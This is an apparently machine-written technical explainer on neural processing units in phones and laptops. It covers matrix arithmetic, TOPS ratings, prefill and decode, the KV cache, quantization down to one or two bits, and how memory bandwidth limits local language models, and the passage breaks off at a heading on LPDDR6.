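# On-device neural processing units in phones, laptops and edge hardware

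## What a neural processing unit is and what it is for

A neural processing unit (NPU) is a block of circuitry that runs trained neural networks at low power. It usually shares a chip with the other processors of a phone or laptop. Live transcription is a typical use. A phone in airplane mode can still turn speech into text if the speech model is stored on the phone, because the audio doesn't have to go to a server. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. Training, which produces the model and takes much more computation, is done beforehand on other hardware.

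Most of the work takes place on one piece of silicon, the system on a chip (SoC), which holds several kinds of processor. The central processing unit (CPU) runs the operating system and the transcription app, and passes sound from the microphone to the speech model. The graphics processing unit (GPU) draws the screen, and some apps also use its many small cores for neural-network arithmetic. The NPU does little besides this arithmetic. All three normally share the same main memory, which must hold the model while it runs. The CPU stays active even when the NPU runs the model. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, measured language models on four phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips and found that the CPU could still account for up to 30% of the measured energy, largely because it kept checking whether the NPU had finished.

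Whisper, a family of models from OpenAI, is a common choice for speech recognition. Its audio encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into lists of numbers, and its text decoder then produces the transcript one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. In *WhisperKit*, Durmus, Okan and colleagues (2025) run both parts on the Neural Engine, Apple's name for its NPU. In *NPUsper*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a transcription system for a Samsung phone and a Snapdragon laptop. They ran the same 200 Whisper tasks on a GPU and an NPU. The NPU finished three times as fast and drew an average of 1.14 watts, compared with 1.99 for the GPU. It therefore used roughly a fifth of the energy, which is an important saving on battery-powered devices.

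### Why a fixed-purpose block uses less energy

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and produces another list. To compute each number in the new list, the processor multiplies every number in the old list by a weight and adds up the products. The numbers that training sets are called parameters, and nearly all of them are weights.

If a layer's input is (2, 1, 3) and the weights for its first output are (0.5, −1, 0.2), that output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Each additional output needs its own three weights. When each set of weights is a row of a matrix W, the whole layer is one multiplication, y = Wx, where x is the list of inputs and y is the list of outputs. If many inputs go through together, x becomes a matrix as well. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, while the operations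 between layers, such as rescaling a list or setting its negative numbers to zero, handle each number only a few times. Matrix multiplication therefore takes up nearly all the arithmetic. For one large version of Whisper, Durmus and colleagues count 2.27 trillion operations to encode a single 30-second window of sound.

A CPU is poorly suited to the enormous number of repetitive operations in matrix multiplication. It can run any program because it executes a stream of simple instructions, but it has to fetch and decode each one first. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) puts the energy for fetching and interpreting an instruction at 10 to 4,000 times the energy of a simple operation such as an addition. That overhead is acceptable in a word processor, but the steps of a matrix multiplication are known in advance, so almost all of it is wasted.

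An NPU avoids most of the overhead of processing instructions by having one instruction start a large batch of multiplications. It also works mainly with low-precision number formats, which need less circuitry and less data movement. Google applied the same principle in its data centers with the tensor processing unit, and *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* puts the gain in performance per watt at roughly 50 times. That figure is for server chips and can't be assumed to hold for phones.

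Cai and colleagues give rough peak speeds for the three processors in a recent phone: 0.5 trillion operations per second (TOPS) for the CPU, 4 for the GPU and over 15 for the NPU. The comparison somewhat overstates the NPU's advantage because its figure is for 8-bit numbers, while the GPU's is for 16-bit numbers and the CPU's is for 32-bit numbers.

*Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* points out that once specialised circuitry has made arithmetic so efficient that it needs almost no resources, memory becomes the limit, because a chip can't multiply numbers faster than they arrive. This limit matters more for language models than for anything NPUs did before.

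### Prefill, decode, the KV cache and quantization

A language model on a phone runs in two phases with different hardware limits. Suppose a user pastes in a 1,000-token email and asks for a summary. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes all 1,000 tokens together. The chip uses each weight it reads from memory for all of those tokens, so the limit is how fast it can multiply. In the second phase, decode, the model generates the summary one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. A 50-token summary takes about 50 passes, and each pass reads the model's weights again to produce one token, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the processor can read.

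Cai and colleagues recorded 1,463.7 tokens per second in prefill and about 23 in decode on an NPU, using GENIE, Qualcomm's software for running language models. At those rates, processing the email takes 0.7 seconds and generating the much shorter summary takes more than two.

Decode would be even slower without the KV cache. Producing each new token requires intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The software keeps these in memory instead of recomputing them. After the 1,000-token email and 50 tokens of summary, the cache holds entries for 1,050 tokens, and the next token adds another.

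This steady growth is difficult for an NPU to handle because NPUs normally execute a static graph, a plan of operations that a compiler prepares in advance with the size of every list fixed. According to Lee and colleagues, Qualcomm's version of Whisper reserves a cache of 200 positions and computes over all 200 at every step, including the first, when nearly all of them are empty. If the cache has M positions and the output stops after T tokens, the NPU processes M × T positions, but only 1 + 2 + … + T, or T(T + 1)/2, are necessary. The ratio is 2M/(T + 1), so with M = 200 and an output of ten tokens, the NPU does about 36 times as much of this arithmetic as necessary. Lee and colleagues reduce the excess by compiling a series of graphs that each produce a few tokens, with the cache sized to match.

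Quantization also reduces the memory problem, by storing numbers in fewer bits. Suppose a weight is 0.3127. Sixteen bits can hold it almost exactly. Four bits allow only 16 different values, and if those values are 0.1 apart, the model uses the nearest one, 0.3. A billion weights then take up half a gigabyte instead of two, so the processor reads a quarter as much weight data for each token during decode.

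Rounding reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on what gets rounded. Durmus and colleagues shrank a Whisper model from 1.6 GB to 0.6 GB, keeping the few weights with extreme values in 16 bits. The share of words it got wrong rose from 1.93% to 1.96% on clearly read English, and from 11.55% to 12.35% on recordings of company earnings calls. These are a developer's own figures, since several of the researchers work for Argmax, the company behind the software. Rounding the activations as well is riskier. Cai and colleagues found that it more than doubled speed on the NPU and cut energy use by over half, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 4.7% to 20.7% in the Llama models they compared.

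### From a research idea to a laptop requirement

The term "neural processing unit" was in use before phones had one, but with a different meaning. *Neural Acceleration for General-Purpose Approximate Programs* (Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson and colleagues, 2012) used it for hardware that sped up ordinary programs that had nothing to do with AI. A programmer marked a piece of code that could tolerate small errors, a compiler trained a small neural network to imitate it, and the program then called the NPU instead of running the code. In one example, a network with nine inputs, eight hidden units and one output replaced a filter that finds edges in a picture. Across the test programs, the method ran 2.3 times as fast on average and used a third of the energy, with a loss of quality of at most 9.6%.

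Phones got NPUs in 2017. Huawei's Kirin 970, in the Mate 10, came first, and WikiChip lists Apple's A11 Bionic, used in the iPhone 8 and iPhone X, as the second. Android Authority's *It's been 8 years of phone AI chips* (2026) also puts the Kirin first but notes that similar ideas had been around before, particularly in imaging. Apple (2017) said the A11's two-core neural engine could perform up to 600 billion operations per second, or 0.6 TOPS. InfoQ (2017) reported at the launch that its uses included Face ID, which unlocks the phone by recognising its owner, and Animoji, Apple's animated faces.

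Macs gained an NPU in 2020 with the M1 chip. In 2024, Microsoft pushed for faster NPUs in Windows laptops by requiring at least 40 TOPS for any laptop sold under its Copilot+ label. The NPUs in Intel's Meteor Lake and AMD's Ryzen 8000 processors fell short of that minimum, according to Android Authority (2024). Forty TOPS is about 67 times Apple's 2017 figure, although the two figures may refer to different kinds of operation.

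### What NPUs do now, and what language models changed

For most of this period, NPUs handled small tasks that device owners hardly noticed. Built In's *What Is a Neural Processing Unit (NPU)?* lists background blur in video calls, face unlock on phones and voice assistants. Durmus and colleagues write that device makers have been the main users of NPUs, for built-in features such as photo processing and speech recognition, and that a lack of public documentation and tools has kept others out.

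Camera and video work suits the hardware well. A network that separates a face from its background can take images of the same size every time, so it can run as a static graph. The network runs many times a second throughout a video call, so saving about a watt soon makes a noticeable difference to battery life.

Language models suit NPUs less well for two reasons. They are far larger, and even small ones have a billion parameters or more. They also spend much of their time in decode, where fast multiplication helps least. *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* (2026) describes mobile NPUs as often idle during conventional language-model inference. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, NPUs were fastest in prefill, but the CPU was typically fastest in decode, at up to 70 tokens per second.

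That division of labor is not settled. *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (Li, Qi and Chen, 2026) reports nearly the reverse on a phone-class chip. The CPU was up to 1.6 times faster than the NPU in prefill, the NPU was slightly faster in decode, and moving more of the work to the NPU raised energy use by up to 51%. Software probably explains part of the conflict, since any measurement of an NPU also depends on the program running on it. Cai and colleagues ran two programs on the same kind of NPU and found one more than ten times faster than the other in prefill, because the slower program, the open-source llama.cpp, left the NPU's matrix circuitry unused.

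### On-device AI is not the same as AI on the NPU

"On-device AI" means that inference runs on the user's own machine, whether on an NPU or, as is often the case, on the GPU or CPU. Marketing often conflates running on the device with running on an NPU. Microsoft's *All about neural processing units (NPUs)* says that an NPU uses less power than a CPU or GPU and is far more efficient at AI tasks. The Whisper comparison by Lee and colleagues supports that claim, but the language-model measurements by Li and colleagues contradict it.

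TechInsights' *The NPU Will Be the Workhorse of the AI PC* describes PC applications as using the NPU, GPU and CPU in roughly equal proportions, and expects the NPU's share to grow. On phones, Android Authority expects CPUs and GPUs to keep doing much of the work for most third-party apps, because each chip maker requires separate development tools and because CPUs and GPUs are also getting better at running neural networks.

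In December 2026, Hintze's *CPU vs GPU vs NPU im Acer Swift Go 14 AI* tested whether the much-advertised NPU was the reason a thin Intel laptop ran local models tolerably well. Hintze installed Intel's drivers and conversion tools, then ran Whisper and a small language model, Phi 3.5 Mini, on the laptop's CPU, GPU and NPU in turn. All of these runs count as on-device AI, but only those on the NPU use the processor that Microsoft's 40 TOPS rule applies to. A laptop without an NPU can run a local model if it has enough memory, and a phone with a very fast NPU may still send its owner's questions to a server.

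## How an NPU carries out a neural network

The static graph that a compiler prepares for an NPU is a detailed plan for one particular chip. Much of it specifies how to move numbers rather than how to multiply them, because fetching a number from main memory takes far more energy than the arithmetic does.

*TESSERA* (Das, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the building block that Intel, Qualcomm, AMD and MediaTek repeat across their NPUs. The block's matrix unit is a grid of 16 × 16 to 64 × 64 multiply-accumulate (MAC) units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A vector unit next to the grid applies one operation to a whole row of numbers at once. Both use a scratchpad, a fast on-chip memory of 256 KB to 2 MB. The NPU in Intel's Core Series 3 processors has only one such block, with about 4,000 MAC units for 8-bit numbers, two vector processors and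 2 MB of scratchpad (Intel, 2026). A small controller takes jobs from the CPU and distributes them.

Das and colleagues put the energy for reading a byte from main memory at 40 to 200 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with about 5 from the scratchpad and 1 to 3 from the registers beside the MAC units. A good plan therefore fetches each number from main memory as rarely as possible and reuses it as much as possible while it is on the chip.

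### One layer, step by step

An imaginary NPU with a 2 MB scratchpad has to run 128 tokens of a prompt through a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. At one byte per weight, the layer's weights take up 16 MB, eight times the size of the scratchpad.

Absar, Baskaran and colleagues (2026), who work at Qualcomm, explain in *Hexagon-MLIR* how the company's open-source compiler deals with this. The compiler fuses neighbouring operations, so the result of one goes straight into the next instead of going through main memory. It then cuts the data into tiles that fit in the scratchpad and adds commands to copy each tile in and out. For the imaginary layer, it could make 32 half-megabyte tiles, each with all the weights for 128 of the outputs.

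A CPU's cache automatically keeps copies of recently used data, but an NPU's scratchpad holds only what software puts there. *Intel Meteor Lake's NPU* (2024), an independent analysis by Chips and Cheese, says this simplifies the hardware, which doesn't have to track what the memory contains, but gives the compiler more work. AMD's NPUs leave even more to software. According to *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026), the compiler or programmer has to work out where and when each step runs and what route its inputs take.

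When the layer runs, a direct memory access (DMA) engine, which copies data without help from the CPU, brings half a megabyte of activations and the first tile of weights into the scratchpad. The matrix unit then multiplies the activations by the weights. This takes 4,096 multiplications per token for each of the tile's 128 outputs, or 67 million for all 128 tokens.

The vector unit then handles the operations other than matrix multiplication. Here that may be only an activation function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Other parts of a model use normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, or softmax, which turns a list of scores into fractions that add up to 1. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Language models use it in attention, the step that sets how much weight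 each earlier token gets. The DMA engine then copies the results to main memory, unless the next operation can use them where they are.

The vector unit's work does not always add much time. *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems* (2026) measured matrix multiplications followed by another operation. It found that, on NPUs, the two operations together took barely longer than the multiplication alone, because the compiler ran them at the same time on separate engines.

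### Double buffering

Copying and multiplying also use different circuits, so they can overlap. Suppose the imaginary NPU has 16,384 MAC units running at 1.5 GHz, and its main memory delivers 100 GB per second. Loading one tile of weights takes about 5.2 microseconds. Multiplying it takes 67 million ÷ 16,384 = 4,096 clock cycles, or 2.7 microseconds. If the NPU finishes multiplying each tile before loading the next, the 32 tiles take about 255 microseconds.

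With double buffering, the scratchpad has room for two tiles of weights. While the matrix unit works on one, the DMA engine loads the other, and then they swap. All the multiplication except the last tile's now happens during loading, and the layer takes about 170 microseconds.

If loading a tile takes *L* and computing on it takes *C*, double buffering cuts the time per tile from *L* + *C* to the longer of the two. The speedup is at most a factor of two, which occurs when the times are equal. Absar and colleagues note that the gain disappears when either loading or computing takes up all the time. The second buffer also uses scratchpad space that could have held a larger tile.

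### Why the plan is fixed in advance

Apple publishes almost nothing about how its NPU works, but *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) describes it based on reverse engineering. Compiling a network is slow but happens only once. The CPU can then dispatch the compiled program repeatedly. Each time, it posts a short command that names the program and its data, and the NPU runs the program and signals when it has finished. The hardware steps through a fixed series of data movements and multiplications, rather than following a stream of instructions as a CPU does.

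That series can't depend on a value computed along the way. Suppose a camera app needs to remove noise only from dark pictures. The NPU can't measure the brightness and then decide whether to run the noise-removal network. The app can run the network every time and discard the result for bright pictures, or let the CPU decide. A loop is possible if the number of repetitions is known beforehand, because the compiler can write out every repetition.

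Sizes are normally fixed because they determine the tile boundaries and copy commands. The imaginary layer's plan reserves half a megabyte for the activations of 128 tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would need about 4 MB, twice the size of the scratchpad, so it needs a different plan or several passes. The documentation for ONNX Runtime's *QNN Execution Provider*, which runs models on Qualcomm's NPUs, tells developers to replace every variable size with a specific number and says that loops and if-statements are not supported. AMD's *Model Compilation and Deployment* describes software that compiles a model when an app first loads it and can save the result, so that later launches don't have to compile it again. An update to the NPU's driver can make the saved copy unusable.

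### What a TOPS figure counts

The peak speed of an NPU follows from two numbers. Each MAC unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, which count as two operations, so

peak operations per second = 2 × number of MAC units × clock rate.

The imaginary NPU can perform 2 × 16,384 × 1.5 billion = 49.2 trillion operations per second, or about 49 TOPS. Qualcomm's *A guide to AI TOPS and NPU performance metrics* gives the same formula. The formula also fits real chips. Intel's *Lunar Lake AI Hardware Accelerators* (2024) gives the Meteor Lake laptop chip 4,096 MAC units at 1.4 GHz, for 11.5 TOPS. Its successor, Lunar Lake, has three times as many units at 1.95 GHz, for 48 TOPS.

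The formula doesn't account for memory or software, and the clock rate it uses is usually the chip's maximum. If the example NPU slows to 1 GHz to save power, its peak falls to 33 TOPS.

The number format matters even more. Qualcomm calls 8-bit integers (INT8) the industry standard for TOPS figures, but some advertisements don't state the format. On Lunar Lake, 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16) run at half the INT8 rate. Some designs can do two 4-bit (INT4) multiplications in place of one 8-bit multiplication, which doubles the figure again. Storing weights in 4 bits doesn't guarantee this gain. Bryngelson found that Apple's M1 expands them to 16 bits before multiplying, so 4-bit storage reduces memory traffic but doesn't speed up the multiplication.

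Sparsity can raise the advertised TOPS figure further. If many of a model's weights are zero, a suitable chip can skip those multiplications, and some vendors count them as if they had been performed. MIPS advertises a single engine of its licensable NPX6 NPU design at over 250 TOPS, or over 440 "with sparsity". Only the lower figure applies to a model without enough zeros in the right places.

| What the headline counts | Peak of the imaginary NPU |
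|---|---|
| FP16, at half the INT8 rate | 25 TOPS |
| INT8 | 49 TOPS |
| INT4, at twice the INT8 rate | 98 TOPS |
| INT4, with half the multiplications skipped | 197 TOPS |

### Why real workloads fall short of the peak

Even with double buffering, the hypothetical layer takes 170 microseconds to perform 4.3 billion operations. That is 25 TOPS, about half the INT8 peak, because the matrix unit spends about half the time waiting for weights.

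Taka, Roesti and colleagues (2025), in *Striking the Balance*, ran into the same problem on a real AMD laptop chip whose NPU has a theoretical peak of 50 TOPS. They multiplied 8-bit matrices about 4,000 numbers on a side. The tile shape that kept each of the 32 cores busiest should have given 48.36 TOPS, but the NPU managed only 17.86. Each core was producing a 64 × 64 patch of the output, so the whole NPU covered 256 × 512 at a time and had to read one input matrix about eight times and the other about 16 times. Larger patches of 144 × 144 cut this to roughly four and seven. The cores themselves became less efficient, but with less waiting the total rose to 37.35 TOPS. (The larger patches also wrote 8-bit rather than 16-bit results, which accounts for a little of the gain.)

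The team's best 8-bit result was 38.05 TOPS, 76% of the peak. This is probably close to the most this chip can do, since most of the team worked at AMD and tuned the code by hand for matrix multiplication alone.

Complete models also include operations other than matrix operations. Das and colleagues timed six networks on Lunar Lake's NPU, and only ResNet-50, an image classifier, spent most of its time on matrix operations. Their selection exaggerates how much time other operations take, because several of the networks were experimental designs built around operations that NPUs have no circuits for. But the six also included OLMoE, a language model that spent much of its time on softmax and on routing tokens between sub-networks.

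### Where the design breaks down

An NPU can run only the operations that its hardware and compiler support. The software normally splits the model and runs the remaining operations on the CPU, which is known as fallback. In a good case, such as the sample report in AMD's documentation, 398 of a model's 400 operations run on the NPU. The share can be much smaller on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for cameras and other embedded devices, because its compiler can split a model only once. The first unsupported operation and everything after it therefore run on the CPU, according to Axis' *Optimization Tips* for camera developers. For example, if the first unsupported operation is the tenth of 100, the NPU runs only the nine before it.

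Each handover between processors also takes time, because the data may need to be copied and rearranged. Cai and colleagues compared two programs that use the same Qualcomm software to run on the NPU. The program that ran the whole language model on the NPU was nearly twice as fast as the one that ran attention on the CPU. Li and colleagues found that attention took up to 1.5 times as long when it fell back from the NPU to the CPU as when the CPU ran the whole model.

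Falling back to the CPU can be faster, though. *EdgeFlow* (2026) found that normalization and two other operations that involve little arithmetic per number took on average 2.1 times as long on a phone's NPU as on its CPU. The number of splits is also a poor guide to how much time they add. In a test on a phone's GPU, *ExecuTorch* (2026) found that unsupported operations broke an image model into 25 pieces, but copying data between processors took only 5% to 6% of the time.

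Fallback is easy to miss because it usually happens without warning. *ExecuTorch* compared its own NPU software with two widely used alternatives, LiteRT and ONNX Runtime, and found that the alternatives ran most of their work on the CPU. ONNX Runtime can be set to stop with an error instead of falling back, so that users can be sure a benchmark measures the NPU.

A matrix unit works on blocks of a fixed size and fills any unused places with padding. If the blocks are 32 wide, 33 tokens take as long as 64. *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* found that on a phone, the time stayed almost level as tokens were added, then jumped each time another block was needed. The problem is larger in language models because prefill and decode need plans of very different sizes. *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (2025) found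 that using the prefill plan for decode made decode up to eight times slower. Loading a separate plan for decode avoided the padding, but in one task the switch took 29% of the decoding time.

Each time software dispatches work to the NPU, it adds a fixed delay, which can take up most of the running time of a small job. Bryngelson ran a tiny three-step image network on an M1 and found that each run took about 190 microseconds, of which only about 4 were spent on the network itself. Language models run slowly when software dispatches their operations one at a time. On a Snapdragon phone, Li and colleagues found that small steps such as normalization took 8 to 22 times as long as the computation alone, and each token needs hundreds of these steps. Compiling the whole model into one program avoids most of this overhead if the NPU supports every operation.

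On the M1, Bryngelson found a sharp limit at 2 MB. If an operation needs more data than that at one time, the data doesn't fit in the scratchpad, and the NPU stalls while it fetches the rest from main memory. Phones can have a further limit, because their NPUs can address only part of main memory at once. *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* recorded spikes in running time whenever the software had to make a new region addressable.

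### Why a camera network fits better than text generation

Most camera networks avoid all four problems. The pictures are always the same size, the operations are common ones, and each run contains enough work to make the dispatch overhead negligible. They also reuse their weights heavily. A typical layer is a convolution, which applies one small grid of weights at every position in the picture. With 64 × 64 positions, the NPU uses each weight 4,096 times after loading it once. Bryngelson found that Apple's NPU was 3.8 times as fast as the GPU on the same chip for a convolution of this type, and nine times as energy-efficient.

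During text generation, or decode, the imaginary layer processes one token at a time instead of 128, so it uses each weight only once per load. Loading the weights still takes about 168 microseconds, but the NPU has only 34 million operations to do in that time. It therefore delivers 0.2 TOPS out of a peak of 49, and adding more MAC units would not make it faster because loading the weights limits its speed.

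## How memory sets the size and speed of a local model

Main memory limits both the size and the speed of a language model on a phone or laptop. The model normally has to fit in memory, and during decode the processor has to read the weights from memory again for every token. Simple arithmetic on a few published figures gives a rough estimate of what a device can run.

The capacity limit starts with the size of the weights:

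weight bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8.

A model fits if its weights and KV cache together take up less memory than the operating system and other apps leave free. The weights of a 3-billion-parameter model take up 1.5 GB at 4 bits each, compared with 6 GB at 16 bits. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger because each group of weights also needs a scale factor to convert the stored whole numbers back to their original range. If every 32 weights share a 16-bit scale factor, that adds half a bit per weight and increases the total from 1.5 GB to 1.7 GB.

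The speed limit is

decode tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

For a conventional model with a short prompt, the amount of data read per token is roughly the size of the weights. A phone that reads 60 GB per second can therefore generate at most 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 tokens per second with the 3-billion-parameter model, whose weights take up 1.5 GB. Actual speeds are lower, because no program keeps the memory busy all the time.

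Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models separate the two limits. They contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token, so all of their parameters count towards capacity, but only the active ones count towards speed. An MoE model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, takes up 15 GB at 4 bits but has the same ceiling of 40 tokens per second on a phone that can hold it. (Some software keeps the inactive parts in flash storage to get round the capacity limit.)

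### Which models fit on which devices

The table below applies both formulas to conventional models with 4-bit weights and an almost empty KV cache. The phone figures are for the Snapdragon phones that Cai and colleagues tested, which all have 16 GB of memory and CPUs and GPUs that read it at 57 to 60 GB per second. The laptop column uses Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme, which supports up to 128 GB and has a peak bandwidth of 224 GB per second according to HotHardware's *Inside Snapdragon X2 Elite*. The large-memory machine is Apple's Mac Studio desktop with the M5 Ultra chip, for which the review site Notebookcheck lists up to 512 GB of memory and 1.2 TB per second of bandwidth.

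| Parameters (4-bit weights) | Phone, 60 GB/s | Thin laptop, 224 GB/s | Mac Studio, 1,200 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion (1.5 GB) | 40 tokens/s | 149 tokens/s | 800 tokens/s |
| 8 billion (4 GB) | 15 tokens/s | 56 tokens/s | 300 tokens/s |
| 30 billion (15 GB) | does not fit | 15 tokens/s | 80 tokens/s |
| 70 billion (35 GB) | does not fit | 6 tokens/s, if enough memory is fitted | 34 tokens/s |

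The comparison is a little unfair to the phone, because its bandwidth is a measurement and the other two are theoretical peaks.

The phone doesn't have enough memory for the 30-billion-parameter model, since 15 GB of weights would leave 1 GB for everything else. A laptop with plenty of memory can hold the 70-billion-parameter model, but would take at least 78 seconds to write a 500-token answer. More expensive laptops have faster memory. Apple's specifications for the *MacBook Pro (16-inch, M5 Pro or M5 Max)* list up to 614 GB per second of memory bandwidth, which raises the maximum speed for that model to about 18 tokens per second.

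Many phones have much less than 16 GB of memory. For *MNN-AECS*, a study of energy use during decode, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2025) used seven phones, including a Samsung Galaxy A56 with 8 GB and an iPhone 12 with 4 GB. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would take up half of the Samsung's memory and all of the iPhone's.

### Why more TOPS do not speed up decode

Decode needs little arithmetic. It takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 billion operations per token. At 40 tokens per second, that is 0.24 TOPS, or about half of a phone CPU's peak. An NPU with 15 TOPS could in theory process 2,500 tokens per second, but the memory delivers enough weights for only 40, so doubling the NPU's speed would not make decode any faster.

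Cloud servers avoid much of this problem by processing requests from many users together, so that one read of the weights produces a token for each of them. As Huang and colleagues point out, a phone normally has one request from one user, so it has no others to combine it with.

An NPU can have a lower maximum decode speed than the CPU beside it. Cai and colleagues measured only 39.7 GB per second on the NPU's direct path to main memory, which limits the 3-billion-parameter model to 26 tokens per second. The NPU has a faster route that copies data in two steps, but programmers find it hard to use fully. The NPU's cache was 1 MB, compared with 12 MB for one group of CPU cores. These differences help explain why the CPU usually decoded faster in their tests.

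In recent Apple chips, NPU compute has grown faster than memory bandwidth. The M6, introduced in August 2026, has up to twice the peak NPU compute of earlier generations, but its memory bandwidth is 170 GB per second, compared with 153.6 for the M5, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026). A model that fits on both chips could process a long prompt up to twice as fast on the M6, but its maximum decode speed would rise by only 11%.

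Speculative decoding is one way to use the spare compute. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, reading its weights once. If the main model accepts an average of three tokens per pass, the ceiling for the 3-billion-parameter model rises from 40 to 120 tokens per second, before accounting for the draft model's running time. The gain depends on how many of the draft tokens are accepted, so it is larger for predictable text.

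### How a long context fills a phone

The KV cache adds to both limits because it takes up memory and the processor has to read it for every new token. Its size is

cache bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens.

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Each attention layer has several heads, which compare tokens in different ways. The head dimension is the length of the list of numbers that each head stores for a token.

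Apple's on-device model has 26 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024). With 16-bit keys and values, each token adds 2 × 26 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 106,496 bytes to the cache, or about 106 KB. The model has 24 query heads, which read from the cache, and each group of three shares one KV head. If every query head had its own KV head, the cache would be three times as large.

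The model has 2.73 billion parameters, which take up about 1.4 GB at 4 bits each. The next table shows how a longer context affects a model of that shape on a phone that reads 60 GB per second from memory.

| Tokens in context | KV cache | Weights and cache | Decode ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 GB | 1.5 GB | 41 tokens/s |
| 12,800 | 1.4 GB | 2.7 GB | 22 tokens/s |
| 32,000 | 3.4 GB | 4.8 GB | 13 tokens/s |
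| 128,000 | 13.6 GB | 15.0 GB | 4 tokens/s |

At 12,800 tokens, the cache is as large as the weights, and the maximum generation speed has fallen by about half. At 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the cache would fill nearly all of a 16 GB phone's memory, even though the model is small.

On an NPU, decoding can be slowed even when the context is short, because a static graph also computes over the empty positions in its cache. Cai and colleagues estimate that decoding could run 20% to 24% faster without this unneeded computation.

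Developers can shrink the cache in several ways. Storing its values in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size. Another way is to limit most attention layers to recent tokens. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a later report with the same title, describes Apple's 2025 server model, in which three out of every four attention layers cover only the latest 4,096 tokens. For a context of 32,000 tokens, this cuts the cache by about two thirds.

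In Apple's 2025 on-device model, the last 37.5% of the layers produce no keys and values of their own and reuse those of earlier layers, which makes the cache 37.5% smaller. This also shortens the wait for the first token by about the same proportion, because prefill mainly serves to fill the cache and the prompt can skip layers that add nothing to it. Sharing the cache this way and using 8-bit values would together reduce the 2024 model's cache for 32,000 tokens from 3.4 GB to 1.1 GB.

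### Reducing weights to two bits

Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the memory a model needs and raises its maximum speed. In 2024, Apple said it could compress its on-device model to 3.5 bits per weight without a significant loss of quality. The 2025 model has about 3 billion parameters and uses only 2 bits for most of its weights. At 2 bits each, 3 billion weights take up about 0.75 GB, an eighth of their size at 16 bits. A phone that reads 60 GB per second could then generate at most 80 tokens per second. The table that converts tokens into lists of numbers uses 4 bits per weight, so the real model is slightly larger.

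Two bits can represent only four values. Apple used −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, each multiplied by a scale factor. If the scale factor is 0.2, every weight has to become −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.3. A weight of 0.31 becomes 0.3, which is a small change, but a weight of 0.19 becomes 0.1, losing almost half its value.

A poorly chosen scale factor can make most of a layer's weights inaccurate. Suppose nearly all the weights in a layer lie between −0.3 and 0.3, but one is 2.0. If the scale stretches to include the outlier, the four available values become roughly −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, and every ordinary weight rounds to one of the middle two. Cutting the outlier down to 0.3 is usually better because it keeps the other weights more accurate. Apple's method learns during training how much of the range to cut off.

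Rounding a finished model this coarsely would damage it badly, so Apple used quantization-aware training, which applies the rounding during training. The training software keeps a full-precision copy of the weights. At each step, it runs the model with rounded versions of those weights, measures the error and adjusts the full-precision copy. Over many steps, some weights move to a different one of the four values, and others shift to compensate for rounding errors.

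Rounding complicates this training, which relies on knowing how the error changes when a weight changes slightly. A slight change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move the weight. Apple used a standard solution, the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when it calculates the slope. Apple then added adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained to recover some of the lost quality while the compressed weights stayed fixed.

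The compressed model still lost some quality. Its score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 85.1 to 82.3 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Apple's server model, compressed less severely, to about 3.6 bits, lost only 0.8 points on MMLU and gained 1.1 on IFEval. These are Apple's own results, and they reflect all the compression methods together, including the adapters.

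A loss of 3.4 points is enough to change how the model ranks against its competitors. In Apple's comparison with other small models, it scores 67.85 on MMLU, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B at 66.37, but that score matches the 16-bit version, not the 2-bit version on the phone. The 2-bit version falls behind Qwen, although Qwen would presumably lose accuracy too if compressed that far. The scores don't show whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which would take up the same 0.75 GB, would have been worse.

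The startup PrismML has gone further, cutting a 27-billion-parameter model from 54 GB to about 4 GB by using roughly one bit per weight. Quartz's *PrismML says it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54GB to under 4GB* gives the company's figure of 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro. That is plausible, since the phone's memory bandwidth of 76.8 GB per second allows about 19 tokens per second. PrismML says that overall accuracy falls by a few percentage points and that factual knowledge degrades before reasoning and coding do. If independent tests confirm this, phones could run models of nearly 30 billion parameters that reason fairly well but need to look up facts.

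### Wider buses and LPDDR6

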